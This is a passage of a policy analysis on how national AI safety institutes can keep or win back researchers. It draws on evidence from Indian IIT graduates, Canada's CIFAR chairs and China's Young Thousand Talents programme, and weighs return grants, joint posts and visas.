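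Choudhury and colleagues compared 1,956 people who graduated between 2005 and 2015. About 14% of those who graduated before 2013 had left for graduate school within five years. The new name raised that share by 5.4 percentage points, after allowing for a gradual upward trend. A comparison with two colleges whose status had not changed gave a larger but less precise estimate. Since the teaching was the same, the most likely explanation is that foreign universities recognised and trusted the IIT name.

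Personal networks seem to matter too. Among 39 students who went to leading American PhD programmes in computer science, each extra professor from a student's own IIT made the student about 30% more likely to join that professor's programme. Professors from other IITs made no difference. The sample is tiny, but the contrast suggests that personal connections or inside information help, not just the IIT name.

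An AI safety institute should expect to lose researchers abroad too. Its published work shows foreign employers which of its researchers are good, and former colleagues abroad can recommend them. The institute could reduce the risk by staying obscure, but it would then struggle to recruit. It has one advantage over a university, whose students have to go somewhere when they graduate. The institute already employs its researchers, so it can make the best ones a better offer before they start looking.

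### Canada's AI institutes and research chairs

Canada has tried to make such offers to AI researchers since 2017, when its government launched a national AI strategy with C$125 million for the first five years. The strategy supports three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds research chairs at the institutes. Most chair holders are university professors, and they receive five years of flexible funding.

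Some researchers in Canada have held company and academic posts at the same time. Doina Precup led DeepMind's Montreal office while she was a professor at McGill University and held a chair at Mila. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto while advising the Vector Institute. Posts like these let researchers earn a company salary without leaving Canada or their students.

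The *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), by ISED, the federal industry department, is mostly favourable. The number of chairs rose from 113 in 2021–22 to 129 in 2023–24, when chair holders supervised 310 graduates, nearly twice the target for 2026. In a survey, 61% of chair holders had considered a research post abroad, and 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money.

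ISED treats the 61% as evidence that the chairs attract and retain researchers. That is plausible, but the survey covered only people who had accepted a chair. It can't show how many researchers turned down a chair and left, or how many of the chair holders would have stayed in Canada anyway. ISED was also evaluating its own programme.

The evaluation also cites figures from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, on the top 0.5% of AI researchers worldwide. Canada had 10% of them in 2019, the second-largest share, but only 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. ISED attributes the fall to faster expansion in other countries, so it does not prove that many researchers left Canada. The group is also small enough that a few moves could change the ranking a lot. Still, Canada's share fell while it was adding chairs.

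In a letter asking for federal help, CIFAR and the three institutes said some chair holders had left for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT, according to a Canadian Press story carried by FIPA, a Canadian freedom of information group. They had an obvious reason to stress the risk of losing researchers, but two of the three employers they named are universities, so company pay doesn't explain all the departures. The government's new AI strategy expands the chairs programme, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*.

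Canada has been slower to provide computing power. People interviewed for the evaluation said access to it helps attract researchers, but most stages of a project to give them dedicated machines ran one to two years late. Equipment was scarce, and many organisations had to agree on purchases and who would get access. A researcher with an offer from a company would be unlikely to wait that long.

Canada's AI safety institute, which the government launched in November 2024, draws heavily on this network. CIFAR runs the institute's programme of researcher-led projects, whose first two directors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, both held CIFAR chairs. People interviewed for ISED's evaluation said the chairs' flexible funding had let researchers move quickly into subjects such as AI safety. The government could therefore start an institute without first hiring a full research staff.

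However, the institute has little control over whether these researchers stay, because universities employ them and CIFAR funds their chairs. Those who also work for a company could help with general methods, but not with tests of that company's models.

Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila and stayed in Montreal, shows how valuable one researcher can be to a country. Canada and Germany promised his non-profit, LawZero, C$300 million, more than the C$208 million that CIFAR received for ten years of chairs, training and related research. No chairs programme can count on keeping someone like him, but the chance of doing so is a reason to try hardest to keep the strongest researchers.

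### China's offers to scientists abroad

China has tried to bring researchers back after they leave. Its Young Thousand Talents programme, set up in 2010, offered full-time posts to scientists under 40 who were working overseas. According to Inside Higher Ed, each scientist received a personal payment of 500,000 yuan (about $74,000), plus 1 million to 3 million yuan to start a laboratory. The programme was open to all nationalities, but few scientists from outside China took part.

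*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, *Science*, 2023) is the best-known study of the programme. It compares two groups of scientists who received offers between 2011 and 2013: 339 who had earned PhDs abroad and returned to China, and 73 who declined and stayed overseas. The table shows the two groups before the returnees moved, using figures from Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

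| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The groups differed moderately in output but much more in career position. Most of those who declined already had a faculty job and research funding, while most of those who accepted were working in someone else's laboratory. China offered independence, which mattered much more to people who did not yet have it. The returnees were still strong scientists, ranking at about the top 15% of early-career researchers with Chinese surnames in the United States.

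Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist who had stayed in academia abroad. The two had done their PhDs at the same institution, in the same field and at about the same time, and had similar early publications and citations. After returning, the programme's scientists published 27% more papers than their matches, and 144% more as last author.

Some of that second figure reflects promotion, because a scientist who gets a laboratory starts to appear last on its papers. Returnees published 2.4 times as many last-author papers as their matches, but only 1.4 times as many once the study accounted for funding and team size. This suggests the money and staff produced much of the gain, which is what a return grant is supposed to do. The gains were largest in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs expensive equipment and large teams. AI research has similar needs because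 of its computing costs.

Two features of the comparison may make the programme look more effective than it was. The 339 returnees had all spent at least five years doing research in China, so the comparison leaves out anyone who came back, struggled and left within five years. The programme also interviewed candidates, as HHMI does, and may have recognised promise that didn't show up in publication records.

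A second study, *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022, preliminary draft), followed the programme's scientists for six years after they joined and found no overall gain in their own output. Output fell for the first three years, then recovered enough to make up the loss. The sample covered recruits up to 2017, and about 39% had done their PhDs in China, so the two studies partly measured different people. At the least, a government should not expect a returning scientist to be more productive straight away.

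### Where AI researchers are moving now

The Chinese programme recruited scientists when the United States was much more attractive to newcomers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. This implies that arrivals had fallen by about 45% before that year. The United States still has more AI researchers than any other country, and in spring 2026 more were entering than leaving, according to Fortune (2026).

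Most Chinese AI researchers who were already established in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers with undergraduate degrees from China who were at American institutions and had a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose freely downloadable models are among the best of their kind, so even a 10% loss can matter a great deal.

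Younger researchers seem more likely to stay in China or go back. Nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese first degrees were working in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Economist found that, among Chinese researchers at NeurIPS with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% to 28% between 2019 and 2025. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* described thousands of Chinese academics leaving America. It cited uncertain funding, a more hostile American policy and larger research budgets in China.

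A country can also rely on researchers who never leave, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek shows. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 people who wrote the company's main papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 53.5% had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. About 70% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China, but that is weak evidence of how often Chinese researchers return in general, because everyone in the sample had worked on papers for a Chinese company.

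India and Canada still lose more AI researchers and developers than they gain. India had the largest net outflow of any country in the AI Index data for 2025, more than twice Canada's, according to ThePrint. Canada's institutes and chairs have not stopped the outflow, though it might have been larger without them.

Researchers in all fields are also moving abroad less. The consultancy BCG (2026) reported that international moves by people with PhDs had fallen by 19% in a year, and that English-speaking countries were losing ground to continental Europe. This could help Germany's new institute recruit and may make it harder for the British institute to find foreign researchers.

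### What a country gains when researchers leave

Emigration has benefits for the country people leave. One is that the chance of a well-paid job abroad gives more people a reason to study a difficult subject, and some of them will stay. A short calculation shows how large this effect has to be. If a share *m* of the people a country trains leave, the country keeps 1 − *m* of them. To end up with as many as it would have had if nobody could leave, it must increase the number it trains by

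*m* / (1 − *m*)

The table applies this to the Indian emigration rates.

| Group | Share who leave | Extra people the country must train |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 36% | 56% |
| Top 100 | 62% | 163% |
| Top 10 | 90% | 900% |

Better incentives to study might produce 56% more good engineers over time, if there were enough university places, but they could hardly produce ten times as many people of the highest ability. The incentive to study is therefore a good reason to accept emigration in general, but a weak reason to ignore the loss of the strongest researchers.

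An institute has a fixed number of posts, so it would benefit differently. If a few years there led to good jobs abroad, more people would apply and the institute could be more selective. That would help only if the recruits stayed long enough to do useful work.

Researchers who return also help their colleagues. Ash and colleagues found that researchers in the departments the Chinese returnees joined eventually published about 0.6 more papers each. They did not report more grant funding, which suggests that they published more because they learned from the returnees. But the extra papers appeared in respectable journals rather than the top tenth. The effect was also larger in large departments, so a small institute might gain less.

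A 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang and colleagues found bigger benefits. According to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, local collaborators produced work of about 15% higher quality, measured by citations, three years after they worked with a returnee. One additional returnee at a typical institution was also associated with a gain of about 17% among local scientists who had never worked with one. Some of this could be because returnees choose institutions that are already improving.

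Emigrants can help without returning by writing papers with former colleagues or taking on those colleagues' students. These benefits depend on emigrants being free to share what they know and colleagues at home being able to use it.

### When the new employer is a foreign company

A researcher who moves to a foreign university usually keeps publishing, so the old institute can still use the results. One who joins another country's AI safety institute may be even more useful to the old one, since several of the institutes share testing software. Companies keep more of their work private, and a researcher who joins one may know how the old institute tests models, which could help the company prepare its next model to pass those tests.

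The government also loses the option of calling on that person in an emergency. For example, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their models back in September 2026, a British employee of an American company could not have tested its newest model for the British government. But people who have worked at a safety institute might persuade their new employer to take testing more seriously. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens.

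Researchers can join a foreign company without moving abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a researcher can leave the AI Security Institute for an American-owned company and stay in the city. They still pay British taxes, can teach at British universities, and could return to the institute without moving house. A country that can't match foreign salaries can still benefit if foreign companies open laboratories there, as Canada has. But those laboratories also make it easier for local researchers to leave public posts.

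### Why small institutes are more exposed

India produces so many engineers that it can lose a third of its best students and still have plenty. A safety institute with only one or two experts on a subject could be left with none if one or two people moved abroad. Suppose each expert has a 10% chance of moving abroad in any year, and the institute can't find replacements. After three years, an institute that started with one expert has a 27% chance of having none. With two experts the chance is about 7%, and with three it is 2%.

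The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but the Indian evidence on alumni suggests that people who have left can help former colleagues follow them. EMBL also lost whole teams when the heads of two laboratories moved to Dresden. The risk of losing everyone is therefore higher than these percentages, although a second expert should still reduce it considerably. Small countries could share the cost by agreeing that each institute will keep experts on certain subjects and lend them to the others.

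### Visas, joint posts and return grants

Visas can help an institute replace researchers who leave, though they can't stop a country's own researchers from leaving. Poorly designed visa rules exclude good people by accident. Britain created a visa for graduates of the world's top 50 universities, but Choudhury and colleagues noted that in 2022 its list included no Indian universities. An IIT graduate who had outscored hundreds of thousands of others in the entrance exam would therefore not have qualified on that degree. An AI safety institute would do better to sponsor people it has assessed itself, as the British one already does.

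For foreign researchers, being able to stay in a country matters as much as being able to enter it. From 2018, Chinese researchers in the United States faced long delays in renewing their visas, and many were unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Sheehan and Zhuang report a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42% felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Foreign researchers are unlikely to accept lower pay for a secure public post if they might lose the right to live in the country.

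*Joint posts* give a country some of a researcher's time when it can't persuade them to move. The wider Thousand Talents Plan often let senior scientists keep their American jobs while also working in China, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). The US Justice Department investigated these arrangements as a possible route for espionage and intellectual property theft. Some of its cases failed, and the government ended the initiative that produced them after accusations of racial profiling. The Young Thousand Talents programme avoided much of this trouble by requiring people to work in China full-time.

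An AI safety institute could share researchers with foreign universities or other safety institutes if both employers agreed in writing on what the person could work on. This would suit research on general methods better than tests of unreleased models, because those tests require keeping companies' secrets.

Return grants are fairly cheap. China offered each scientist about $220,000 to $520,000, or roughly one to three years' pay at the top of the British institute's technical scale. In the rounds that Ash and colleagues counted, 86% of the selected scientists joined (3,083 of 3,589). That rate is high, but these scientists had all applied, so they were already interested in returning.

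The Chinese results suggest that a safety institute should approach postdoctoral researchers and junior company employees, who may return for the chance to lead a small team with its own computing budget. People who already run a well-funded team have less reason to come back, as the 73 scientists who declined China's offer showed. A grant large enough to start a biology laboratory might buy too little computing for AI research, so the institute would have to promise continuing access to its own machines.

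A grant reserved for people living abroad can also encourage researchers to leave. If scientists have to work overseas to qualify for a team and a generous budget, the best young researchers at home have a good reason to emigrate, and some won't come back. An institute can avoid this by offering the same terms to equally good candidates who never left.
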